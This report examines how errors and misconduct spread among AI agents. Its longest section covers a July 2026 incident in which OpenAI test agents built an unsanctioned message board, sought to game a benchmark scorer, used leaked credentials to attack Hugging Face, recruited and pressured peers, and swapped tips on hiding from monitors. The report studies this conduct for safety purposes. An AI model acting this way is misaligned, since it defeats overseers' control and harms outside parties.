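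However, the experiment shows only that a belief can persist without support. It did not test whether a belief can survive clear evidence against it, because the claims were forecasts that the model could not check and nobody showed the agents that the belief was wrong. The standard prompt also told each agent that it tends to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, unless the claim is clearly false, and this instruction probably produced part of the S-shape. An agent described in the prompt as sceptical and independent never accepted the claim, while one supporter could be enough to persuade an agent described as trusting and socially attuned.

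Both models were small and old, and Banerjee and Moghaddas had them answer in one word without reasoning first. Reasoning weakened group effects in experiments by Soffer and colleagues, so more capable agents may behave differently.

The number of supporters needed to sway an agent also depends on how many others it watches. In the post-sharing experiment by Baumann and Starnini, an agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share a post once about six or seven of them had. An agent with 152 contacts needed only about 12 to 18, a much smaller fraction. An agent that reads from many others may therefore join a cascade while most of its contacts are still unaffected.

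### How a few well-connected agents can change a convention

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, studied agreement on a much larger scale, with up to 100,000 simulated agents. Pairs of agents repeatedly chose between two words and scored points if their choices matched. Each agent remembered its last five interactions. To make such large populations feasible, the simulation used choice probabilities already measured from four language models instead of querying the models for each choice.

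For three of the four models, agents reached agreement fastest when each could interact with all the others. Agreement took up to 12 times as long on the sparsest network, where each agent had four neighbours. The network occasionally changed the outcome too. With probabilities from GPT-4o and a population of 100,000, agents always settled on "she" over "he" when all could interact, but always on "he" when each had four neighbours.

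Passaro and colleagues then tested how many stubborn agents, which always used the other word, it takes to overturn an established convention. The table gives the median share of stubborn agents needed to overturn it in at least half of the runs, in a population of 10,000 where a few agents had very many links.

| Where the stubborn agents were | Share of the population needed | Number of agents |
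|---|---|---|
| Best-connected positions | 3% | about 260 |
| Random positions | 16% | 1,600 |
| Least-connected positions | 35% | about 3,500 |

The results varied widely between models and words, which the medians don't show. In some cases a few stubborn agents were enough, and in others almost the whole population had to be stubborn.

This game has no correct word, and agents earn points by matching their partners, so it makes sense for them to conform. The results therefore don't show that agents would give up a correct fact as easily. They do suggest that an error in the best-connected agent could do far more damage than the same error elsewhere. In a company's system, that agent might be a manager or one that writes summaries for all the others.

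### Shared errors and conformity

Agents can agree on a wrong answer without influencing one another. Gradient Institute warns that operators may mistake agreement for corroboration. That warning applies both to this case and to conformity, but the two need different remedies.

Suppose eight of ten agents give the same wrong answer after a discussion. If all eight already had that answer before the discussion, the cause is a shared error, and skipping the discussion would not have helped, though a better model or an independent source might have. If only two had it at first and the other six switched, the cause is conformity, and the operator could have avoided most of the errors by collecting and counting the agents' answers before the discussion.

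The errors shared by Kohli's panel of nine judges are an example of common-cause failure. The judges already answered separately, so keeping them apart could not have prevented those errors.

Recording agents' answers before a discussion helps distinguish contagion from a shared flaw only if the agents haven't already influenced one another. Agents that keep notes may have picked up the error from one another days earlier. Each will then give the wrong answer privately, and an operator who sees only the latest answers will mistake the earlier contagion for a shared flaw.

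### The contact list that never existed

A case from 2025 shows how notes can help an error persist. In the AI Village, a project run by AI Digest, agents built on models from different companies each have their own computer and share a group chat. Four of them were organising an event in San Francisco to celebrate a story they had written. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. The Claude agent took this as an instruction to create a file with that name, and the resulting empty file seemed to confirm that the list existed.

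All four agents, including another Claude agent and one on Google's Gemini, spent four days trying to recover the list, although people in the chat repeatedly told them it had never existed. According to AI Digest's timeline of the project, the o3 agent reported digital fingerprints for files that didn't exist. One of the Claude agents tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the help desk. Eventually they all accepted that there was no list.

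This was almost certainly contagion. Models from three companies might each invent a contact list, but they would be very unlikely to invent the same 93-name list independently. Using different models didn't protect the group, because the other agents accepted the o3 agent's claim without checking it and saved it in their own memories.

Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains why such errors are hard to remove. Within one session, an agent can often check a claim against the log of its own actions. Over longer periods, agents work from summaries of summaries, until only the conclusion remains. The next agent then cannot tell that the conclusion began as a guess.

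Not everything spreads this easily. The Gemini agent emailed the others an image it had made for the story, and they ignored it. AI Digest doesn't know why only some information enters the agents' collective memory. A false claim that gives agents something to do, such as finding a missing file, might be more likely to last than a file that requires no response, but one case isn't enough to test that.

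### Unsafe plans

In Wu and colleagues' experiments on unfinished unsafe work, the first agent was a Qwen model with weakened safety training. It began a harmful task in one of 20 simulated settings, such as a cloud-computing system or an accounts department, inspecting the situation twice without changing anything and then issuing a harmful command. The researchers froze the record before the command ran and gave it to a second agent as if it were that agent's own history, with the single instruction "Continue". They counted only harmful actions that the second agent carried out, using a log that the agents could not alter.

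The table shows how often each model did so in its 20 runs. In the normal runs the agent had a legitimate task, and in the direct runs it received the harmful request with no history.

| Model receiving the work | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Inherited unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
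| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A model that usually refuses harmful requests may still finish harmful work that seems to be under way. GLM 5.3 Flash refused or failed to carry out 90% of direct requests but only 60% of inherited plans. Inheriting a plan changed the Qwen model's result by only a single run, because the model already obeyed most direct requests.

Wu and colleagues also cut the record short, keeping about a quarter, a half or three-quarters of it. With GLM 5.3 Flash, the rate of harm fell to between 5% and 20%. All six harmful outcomes followed cuts that happened to end on a complete command, and none followed the 38 cuts that ended in the middle of reasoning or ordinary text. A complete command seems to be more dangerous than a long explanation of why to run it, although the researchers did not vary the two independently.

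DeepSeek V4 Flash did no harm in its 60 runs with the shortened records, but it never completed the task safely either. It ran out of time in 22 runs and left the task unresolved in the other 38, so its harm rate of zero doesn't show that it resisted the failure or recovered from it.

The benchmark tested each model once per condition in each setting, so the percentages are rough. For example, zero harmful actions in 20 normal runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The unsafe histories were synthetic and all came from one model, and natural failures may be less persuasive. An agent may also be more suspicious of a message from another agent than of its own history.

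The benchmark also covers only one handover, so it can't show how far an unsafe plan would spread along a chain of agents. If every agent passed its work to one other agent and the adoption probability stayed at 40%, the plan would affect an average of 0.67 further agents. At 95%, it would affect an average of 19. But the probability could fall if an agent carries out the harmful command and leaves nothing unfinished for the next one to adopt, or rise if the agent describes what it did as a success and encourages others to copy it.

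An experiment by Google DeepMind offers limited evidence of how a failure can spread over more than one step. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), 100 agents worked together on 71 open mathematics problems. The system copied every successful submission to a library that all the agents could read. One agent found a way to cheat the evaluation, and the trick spread through the library and later through direct messages. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure. Others later challenged the cheating without outside intervention.

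Unlike in the Tencent benchmark, the first failure in this experiment arose naturally, and the agents used the link between them on their own. It is less clear how much of the cheating spread from one agent to another. All the agents faced the same scoring system and the same pressure to succeed, so some might have discovered the trick themselves without seeing it in the library. Rerunning the agents with the library entry removed would help settle this.

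Attackers can also design text or images that make agents pass the attack on, as Wu and colleagues note in their review of earlier simulations.

### What lowers adoption, and what nobody has measured

The experiments suggest ways to make agents less likely to adopt another agent's failure. Telling an agent that a source is unreliable raised the number of supporters it needed from about three to more than nine. Telling it to be sceptical stopped it from accepting any of the forecasts, including plausible ones. An agent that rejects everything its colleagues say avoids their errors but is of little use in a team.

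An agent does better to check a claim against something other agents could not have affected. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, a check rejected incomplete or altered evidence, and the agents then fetched a new copy. All 18 sequential runs succeeded, compared with none without the check. When the same fault also corrupted the new copy, every run failed. Asking the original sender to resend the evidence may therefore not help.

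Agents sometimes get a second look at a site's data without a special check. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs in which an agent lost an observation while working through a website's administration pages. In 82 of them, the agent later received another table of data from the site, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs in which the agent received no further table failed.

For unsafe plans, Wu and colleagues recommend that agents treat inherited work as information rather than permission, and that they check any action against the original task and its limits if it would change something. They also suggest training models on misleading histories so that they learn to stop partway through an unsafe plan, but they haven't tested either idea. They cite earlier work in which defences that reduced the spread of malicious instructions made agents worse at working together, so any test should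 measure both how far unsafe plans spread and how well the agents cooperate.

The largest gap in the evidence is that none of these studies measured how long agents stay affected in a working system. Most don't distinguish agents that recovered from agents that got stuck. The four days in the AI Village are a rough measurement, but they come from a single group that people were actively trying to correct.

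No one has measured how adoption changes over many steps in a real deployment, either. A claim might weaken as agents summarise it, or strengthen as they drop the doubts and repeat the conclusion. To find out, researchers would need to record which agent read which message and what it did next, and to distinguish agents that copied a failure from those that reached it independently. The message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026 is one of the few real cases large enough for such a study.

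These records will be hardest to obtain when agents belong to different organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that failures can then arise from interactions that no single organisation's controls can reach. A company can reset its own agents and delete a false claim from their notes, but it may be unable to tell whether a supplier's agent has saved the claim and will send it back later.

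## Was the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents a common-cause failure or a contagion?

The attack was partly a common-cause failure and partly a contagion. Shared causes explain why so many agents looked for a way to cheat on a test and why they found a place to talk. The attack then spread through what they told one another there. The agents also organised themselves, which neither category describes well.

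*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and records.

### Five days in July

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. The test gives each agent a target program with one known weakness, which it must use to extract a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. But they all installed software from the same package repository, an internal server where they could see traces of one another's downloads and leave text that others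 would find.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help on the unsanctioned message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They spent most of their effort trying to find a way to get a passing score on impossible tasks.

On 10 July one agent posted working credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Early the next morning the same agent extracted private data from the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack, mainly hoping to learn how the test's scorer worked. Early on 12 July many of them stopped running, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

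The whole effort was based on a mistake. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they didn't rely on this method because they thought the scorer would also read their records and reject a flag obtained that way. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed on the first night.

Even this mistaken belief is hard to classify, because an agent could have got it in either of two ways. Agents drew it from the published paper about the benchmark, which was a common input, but the agent that started the board also told a newcomer that the scorer was strict.

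### What the agents shared

About 95% of the attackers ran on one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. The 95% figure alone doesn't show that the model mattered. If 95% of all the agents launched had used the research model, we would expect the same share among the attackers even if the model made no difference.

The model's training is better evidence of a common cause. OpenAI says in its technical report that it trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes in the repository when their tasks depended on files they couldn't reach. In rare cases, agents learned to use improvised channels like this, and training then reinforced the behaviour. Any habit the research model acquired this way would have been present in every copy.

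The tasks were another shared cause. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

But having an impossible task wasn't enough to make an agent join the board. Suppose OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, about the fewest that "tens of thousands" allows, and divided the tasks evenly among them. At least 6,000 agents would have had impossible tasks, and at most a fifth of those would have joined the board. Agents were also more likely to take part if they were allowed to reason for longer.

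OpenAI also unintentionally tested what happens when the messages disappear. Agents had used the repository as a message board in June, and their heavy traffic caused an outage on 4 July. Two days later OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which erased the old messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had built a new board. Erasing the old messages would have ended the behaviour if it had depended only on them, but the model, the impossible tasks and the shared repository were all still there.

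After the restart, another board was active in a different part of the repository about five hours before the main one, and the main board's founder didn't know about it. This points to independent discovery, but only in the sense that the founder hadn't read the earlier messages. The founder could still see other agents' downloads and had the same training as most of them.

Whether that training counts as a common cause or a contagion depends on which agents the population includes. If it includes only the July agents, the training was a common cause. If it also includes the agents that left notes in May, their behaviour spread to the July agents through the model's weights, which is a slow kind of contagion.

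### What passed between the agents

Within three hours of the founder's first message, 53 agents were posting on the main board. In the investigators' paraphrase, the founder reasoned that many agents had "simultaneously discovered messaging", although its own messages had inspired them. Anyone relying on the founder's account would have recorded a common-cause failure. Wijk and colleagues could correct that account because they traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

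After six hours the number had risen only to 76. A contagion that passes from one agent to the next usually speeds up at first. Here, every agent that searched the repository could read the founder's message directly, so growth depended on how many agents searched it. Many more joined on 10 and 11 July, when OpenAI launched further batches.

The evidence for contagion is strongest for the attack itself. On the morning of 11 July, one agent succeeded against Hugging Face, and another reproduced the method and posted it. The share of the board's agents taking part then climbed from about 20% to more than 90% over the day. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined, though some may have done so only briefly. The model, the tasks and the repository had been the same for days, so they can't explain why the agents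 joined when they did.

It can explain why they were so receptive. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the sorting in detail.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
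| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the target program | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The two most common reasons came from a problem the agents already had. Through the board, they got a way to pursue it and learned that others were doing so. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then gave both a shared cause (the impossible task) and a contagion (its peers' behavior) as reasons to continue: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

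The agents ran on the same model, which probably helped their messages spread. Agents often understood posts that seem too terse to make sense, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that similar models working on similar tasks shared enough context to fill the gaps. A post that persuaded one copy of the model was also likely to persuade many others.

Personal mailboxes, a much smaller invention, spread in both ways. On 9 July an agent created one on the board because the main list had become too long, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same problem and created one too, apparently without having seen the first. Later still, an agent inspected another agent's mailbox and explicitly copied the idea. The first two mailboxes had a common cause and the copy was contagion, but counting mailboxes would not distinguish them.

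The clearest case of contagion came after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the repository and used it to regain administrator access. Although two models can have the same idea independently, the later agents would not have come up with the same secret key on their own.

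### Assignments and recruiters

About ten hours after the board began, an agent joined that had the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the research. The new agent issued hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the new agent.

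It also appointed recruiters. They looked for agents near the end of their budgets and asked them to run experiments that could ruin their chances of passing. One agent agreed, then tried to delay its experiment by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that its own score was already lost and that the result would save hundreds. The first agent's reasoning suggests that it gave in.

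This coordination is closer to contagion, because one agent sends an assignment and another acts on it. It doesn't fit the definition of a common-cause failure, in which each agent would have failed without the others. A contagion model could reasonably describe which agents joined the attack and when. It would be worse at estimating the harm, because it counts failures, while the harm comes from the combination of the different jobs that coordinated agents do.

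Suppose an attack takes five steps, and an agent has a 10% chance of completing each one. An agent working alone has a 0.1⁵ chance of completing all five, or one in 100,000. If 50 agents work separately, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 0.05%. If they share every step that any of them completes, the group fails a step only when all 50 agents fail it, which happens 0.5% of the time. The group then has about a 97% chance of completing the attack, even though no agent has become more capable or more willing to do harm.

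The calculation is the usual one for redundant parts, except that the redundancy now helps the attack. It has the same weakness, because adding copies of one model won't help if that model can't carry out one of the steps.

Recruiting also violates the outbreak threshold's assumption that a failure crosses each link with a fixed probability. A recruiter can choose the agents most likely to agree and try a better argument after a refusal, so an adoption probability measured on randomly chosen agents would be too low.

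Organisation sometimes held the agents back. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security), and the first agent complied. However, a search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

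The coordination had its own shared cause. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool, and believes the improvised channels began as an extension of that training. So the agents shared a habit of organising, but they passed particular assignments to each other.

It is hard to say how much the coordinators mattered. All eleven agents identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early on 12 July, and activity then fell sharply. But a large fraction of the other agents stopped at the same time, and the attack had produced little information about the scorer, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue.

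### The German wiki

In September 2026, independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective reported an earlier case on DSEWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki that anyone can edit. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages there over six weeks, under 3,700 names. The number of agents may differ from the number of names, since one agent can use several. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents exchanged tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors.

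The agents first tried to edit a group of German-language wikis on 11 May, according to tbreak, and first succeeded on 24 May. Willison's timeline shows about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, then none from 22 June until they briefly resumed at the start of July.

Wu and colleagues point out that the convergence of so many agents on one obscure wiki is not enough on its own to establish whether they used a hidden channel, received a common input, discovered the site independently or found information about it on the public web. The surge in June is also ambiguous, because messages may have begun to attract more agents or OpenAI may have started a large batch of similar tasks.

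How the agents got there is uncertain, but it is clearer that they influenced one another once they arrived, since they addressed each other and pooled answers.

Two groups of agents can adopt similar habits without one copying the other. Agents on the wiki gave backup pages names beginning with "ZZZ", and agents on the July board began their messages with "zz". Each group had its own practical reason. The wiki agents had noticed a moderator deleting pages in alphabetical order, so pages with "ZZZ" names would be deleted last. The usual tool for reading the July board listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so "zz" put messages at the top. A habit learned in training might also have contributed.

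Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that agents had reached 12 more websites. The researchers think these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had allowed them to use the web. Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the researchers, said that the agents "tried a variety of venues". That variety makes it more likely that the agents shared a habit of looking for places to write than that one address leaked, although agents could have passed several addresses to one another. The next day, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers were still finding new sites.

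### What the investigation could not settle

The records of the July attack are far better than those of the wiki. Wijk and colleagues had the agents' written reasoning as well as their messages, and they could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that produced them.

The main obstacle to separating the causes is the lack of a comparison group. The analysis covered only agents that had used the board. It shows that over 90% of an exposed group joined the attack, but not how many similar agents would have attacked Hugging Face without seeing the board. Some may have done so anyway. OpenAI says that agents in several test runs inferred that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their tasks, and an agent in training had searched the site for a missing file in May.

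The scope that the investigators agreed with OpenAI also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's own account of the most important shared cause. OpenAI removed some details from the report, but the investigators say none of these was important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

The order of events is uncertain in places because the investigators had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. In tests, their median error was about 12 seconds, but where the records contained few known times, an estimate could be wrong by hours, which is long enough to reverse who appears to have influenced whom.

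Finally, the three investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Some of the attackers had run on the same model. The investigators found that its analysis often adopted the point of view of the agent it was describing, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. They checked what they could, but an error that the model shared with the attackers would be easy to miss.

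### Reruns that would separate the causes

Researchers could learn much more by rerunning the agents in a sealed copy of the test, with a simulated Hugging Face, and changing one condition at a time.

| Change | What a large drop in attacks would show |
|---|---|
| Hide the board | Agents influenced one another |
| Replace the impossible tasks with solvable ones | The tasks supplied the motive |
| Use a version of the model trained without any message boards | Training supplied the habit |
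| Keep the findings on the board but remove assignments and appeals | Organisation added something to shared information |

The results might not split the attacks between the two causes. Suppose that hiding the board prevented 95% of the attacks and that making the tasks solvable prevented 90%. The two figures add up to more than 100% because most of the attacks needed both a visible board and unsolvable tasks. There would then be no single percentage of attacks due to contagion, although either change would work as a remedy.

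Researchers would also have to rerun whole groups, because a group without a board would never have received the credentials that made the attack possible.

After the incident, OpenAI ran something close to one of these experiments. It measured how often a model compromised infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary tests, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products, so the lighter setup used for testing was probably another shared cause. But the experiment changed the instructions and the software together, and either change could make an agent less likely to start an attack, less likely to join one, or both.

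Doing all the reruns would require the research model, which OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident. Wijk and colleagues could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, but it accounted for only about one attacker in twenty.

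## What happens when many AI agents trade in the same market?

When many AI agents trade in the same market, a mistake that some of them share can move the price and harm the others. Agents built on similar models tend to place similar orders when they read the same news, which is a common cause. Their orders change the price that every agent reads next, which is contagion through shared-environment coupling, as in a fire sale.

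The price rule that Ross and colleagues use in their simulated market makes the loop easy to follow:

change in price = δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / number of agents

where δ is larger in a thin market, in which each order moves the price further. Suppose 100 agents trade a share priced at $100, and δ is 0.2. A false report makes each agent sell 10 shares, so the price falls by 0.2 × 10 = $2. Each agent also sells two shares for every dollar the price has just fallen. The $2 fall makes each sell four more, which takes off another $0.80, and each later fall is 40% as large as the one before. The price ends up $3.33 lower, of which $2 came from the shared mistake and $1.33 from the agents' reactions to the price.

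If half the agents ignored the report, the price would fall by $1.67 in total. If they all believed it but half ignored falling prices, the total fall would be $2.50. If the agents instead misread the report independently, with each equally likely to buy or sell 10 shares, most orders would cancel out and the price would typically move by about 20 cents at first. In a market where each trade moved the price twice as much, the original mistake would lower the price by $20.

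### Better traders and a worse crowd

Ross and colleagues tested language models in a market with one asset. Its true value started at $100, rose to $120 a third of the way through each run, and fell to $90 two-thirds of the way through. In each run, copies of one model traded alongside simulated traders that bought and sold at random. The language model agents received recent prices, their own cash and share holdings, and a noisy estimate of the true value.

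When the AI agents had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value as they replaced more of the random traders. When AI agents did all the trading, the average gap between the price and the true value was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three on general tests, but it traded the most cautiously and so corrected the price more slowly.

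Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high. When the value jumped to $120, an agent that believed the comments would estimate the value at about $92–96 and sell at $100, when it should have bought. With only AI agents trading, the price was five to seven times further from the true value than with only random traders. Sonnet's orders pushed the price in the right direction 42% of the time, Haiku's 54% and Gemini's 68%. With neutral comments, all three models' orders had done so 100% of the time.

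This test probably overstates how easily news could mislead the models, because the comments also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, which some agents may simply have followed.

Better models can create riskier systems, the study's title claim, if their errors are smaller but more correlated. Suppose a weak model's errors have a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.1 between agents, while a better model's have a variance of 2 and a correlation of 0.5. Across a very large number of agents, the average error has a variance of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 with the weak model and 0.5 × 2 = 1 with the better one. Each agent gains by switching to the better model, but if they all switch, the variance of their average error rises to 2.5 times its original level.

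Ross and colleagues found that more capable models act more alike, which supports part of this argument. Their market runs don't test the rest, because each run used copies of a single model, which already shared the same tendencies, and the study didn't vary the number of agents. The runs show that agents with the same false information can destabilise a market, but not that replacing weaker models with stronger ones would.

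### An automated adviser for every client

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated a market in which AI agents manage money for many clients. Each agent forms views on 20 shares, checks its client's risk every day and trades. The share returns come from 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022. The agents follow fixed rules and aren't language models, but Kohli set the correlation between providers' views at 0.48, based on the study by Ross and colleagues.

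The simulation has a monoculture floor, a limit on how much variety a large number of clients can add. The number of independent investors that the whole population is worth can't exceed

1 / ((1 − h) × C), where C = ρ + (1 − ρ)H

Here h is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from their clients' own circumstances, ρ is the correlation between providers, and H is the chance that two random clients use the same provider. One provider had 80.5% of chatbot use in September 2026, which makes H about 0.66. With ρ at 0.48 and h at 0.4, C is 0.82 and the limit is about 2.0 investors. Spreading clients perfectly across providers would raise the limit only to 3.5. The limit depends heavily on h, which Kohli assumed. If h were 0.8, the limit would be about 6 with H and ρ unchanged.

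Kohli also derived a multiplier for synchronized selling, which increases an initial fall by a factor of 1/(1 − κ). Here κ is the size of each round of falls relative to the one before, which was 0.4 in the opening example. κ rises in proportion to the agents' share of the market. If κ is 0.2 when agents hold 5% of the market, it is 0.8 when they hold 20%, and the multiplier rises from 1.25 to 5.

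The full simulation produces less extreme price moves because it uses a more realistic price rule, in which selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far. Kohli found that in the worst 1% of five-day periods, agents caused a fall of 0.62% when they held 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Agents that checked risk daily and traded at once caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by older automated advisers, which had the same views but reviewed clients once a month on staggered dates.

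Putting more clients on one model did not make these market-wide falls worse. An agent usually sells one share to buy another it rates more highly, so agents with similar ratings move clients into the same shares without much selling of the market as a whole. Market-wide selling came mainly from automatic risk rules. Half the agents cut their holdings when volatility passed a target, and 30% halved a client's holdings after the client had lost 15%. Clients also consulted their agents more often after large price moves.

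The evidence that concentration causes crowding is weaker than Kohli's conclusion suggests. Moving clients from one dominant provider to ten equal ones reduced crowding in individual shares by at most about 5%, presumably because different providers' models still produced such similar outputs.

Concentration mattered more when one provider's model was wrong about the whole market. A false pessimistic signal lowered prices by 1.05% if it reached only the provider with 80% of clients, and by 0.19% if it reached only one of ten equal providers. If it reached every provider, prices fell by about 1.2–1.3% regardless of how clients were divided among them.

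### Which changes reduced the extreme falls

Kohli tested several changes with agents holding 5% of the market.

| Change | Effect on the extreme falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | None measurable |
| More personal advice (h = 0.8) | 6% larger |
| Random noise added to agents' views | Up to 12% larger |
| Spread each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
| Cap agents at 10% of daily volume once they pass 20% | 35% smaller |
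| Give clients different risk rules | 52% smaller |
| Last three together | 63% smaller |

The three successful changes alter how agents trade, whatever model they run on. Together they had no measurable cost to clients, while the strongest noise cost clients the equivalent of 2.26% a year.

Which change worked best also depended on the agents' risk rule. When every agent sold in response to volatility, varying the rules cut extreme falls by 65% and slower trading cut them by 19%. When every agent sold after losses, slower trading cut them by 34% and varying the rules had no clear effect. According to Kohli, agents with volatility targets mostly respond to the same outside turbulence, which slower trading can't change. Agents that sell after losses are more often responding to falls they caused themselves, and slower trading makes those falls smaller.

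Nagaraj and Lee's advice to limit dependence on any one model makes sense as protection against a fault in that model. In Kohli's simulation, however, using different models did not help when the agents followed the same selling rule.

### Fifteen trading systems and a false headline

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reviewed 15 academic designs for AI trading agents. Twelve used a model from the GPT-4 family, and most read news, company accounts and prices. None described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. One popular system, TradingAgents, took more than four minutes per decision. Seven teams had released their code, and none of those releases enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. However, these releases are research prototypes with no code for sending orders to a broker, and some have since moved to newer models.

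To find out how much damage the missing controls could cause, the study asked three current models what they would do with 300 shares in various situations. After one unsourced headline about an accounting investigation, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash always sold, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares. The study then simulated an hour of trading by agents that made the same choices as these models. The table shows the average price drop with 400 agents.

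| Shock | No agents | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Large investor sells | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Crash like that of May 2010 | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% |

Luna never traded on price changes alone, so its results help to separate common-cause failure from contagion. Its agents crashed the market after the headline as badly as the others did, so their shared response to the news was enough to cause the crash. In the other two rows, where there was no news, DeepSeek and Gemini made the falls worse through contagion, by selling as the price dropped, while Luna's agents did not add to the falls.

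The remedies also differed in which shocks they worked against. Requiring a second source for news prevented the headline crash but did not help with the other two shocks. Stopping an agent from trading once it had lost 3% prevented most of the damage from falling prices, but some headline crashes still happened because agents sold before they had lost anything. A rule that froze new orders after a sudden fall, without consulting the model, worked against all three shocks and reduced the average fall after the headline to 1.1%.

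Stop-loss orders, a common safety measure, made things much worse in the simulation. They sell an agent's shares after a 3% loss instead of stopping the agent. With these orders, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks, because each sale pushed other agents past their own limits. The pause that American exchanges already use for large price moves didn't start in any of 300 main runs with 200 or 400 agents. It compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, and the agents sold slowly enough for that average to fall too.

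Testing agents on old hoaxes may give false reassurance. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when it saw the original message, and many of its other answers identified the hoax. When the message said "the President" instead of Obama's name, Gemini sold in 96% of cases.

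### Would real traders act so alike?

Real traders have different goals, information and limits, which should make their orders less alike. A pension fund may hold shares that a day trader sells, and a fund with spare cash can buy while an indebted one has to sell. Simulations can leave out much of this variety. In the market that Ross and colleagues built, agents began with similar portfolios and so ran out of cash or shares at similar times. This was the main influence shared by agents running on different models. In Kohli's simulation, the other investors only absorb the agents' orders. Real investors might buy cheap shares and make a crash less severe, or sell before the agents do and make it worse.

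*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tested several kinds of variety. The table shows how often the false headline caused a fall of at least 5%. The tests used DeepSeek except where the models were mixed.

| Population | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, prompt and four-minute decision cycle | 93% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Five types of investor | 4% | 100% |
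| Headline reaches only half the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Decision cycles of 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |

Different goals and schedules helped much more than different models, which supports the objection. But they mostly raised the number of agents needed for a crash. With varied decision cycles, 600 agents still crashed the market in 97% of runs. Variety also created a new problem. One of the investor types sells when prices fall, and adding it made Luna's agents amplify falls they had previously ignored.

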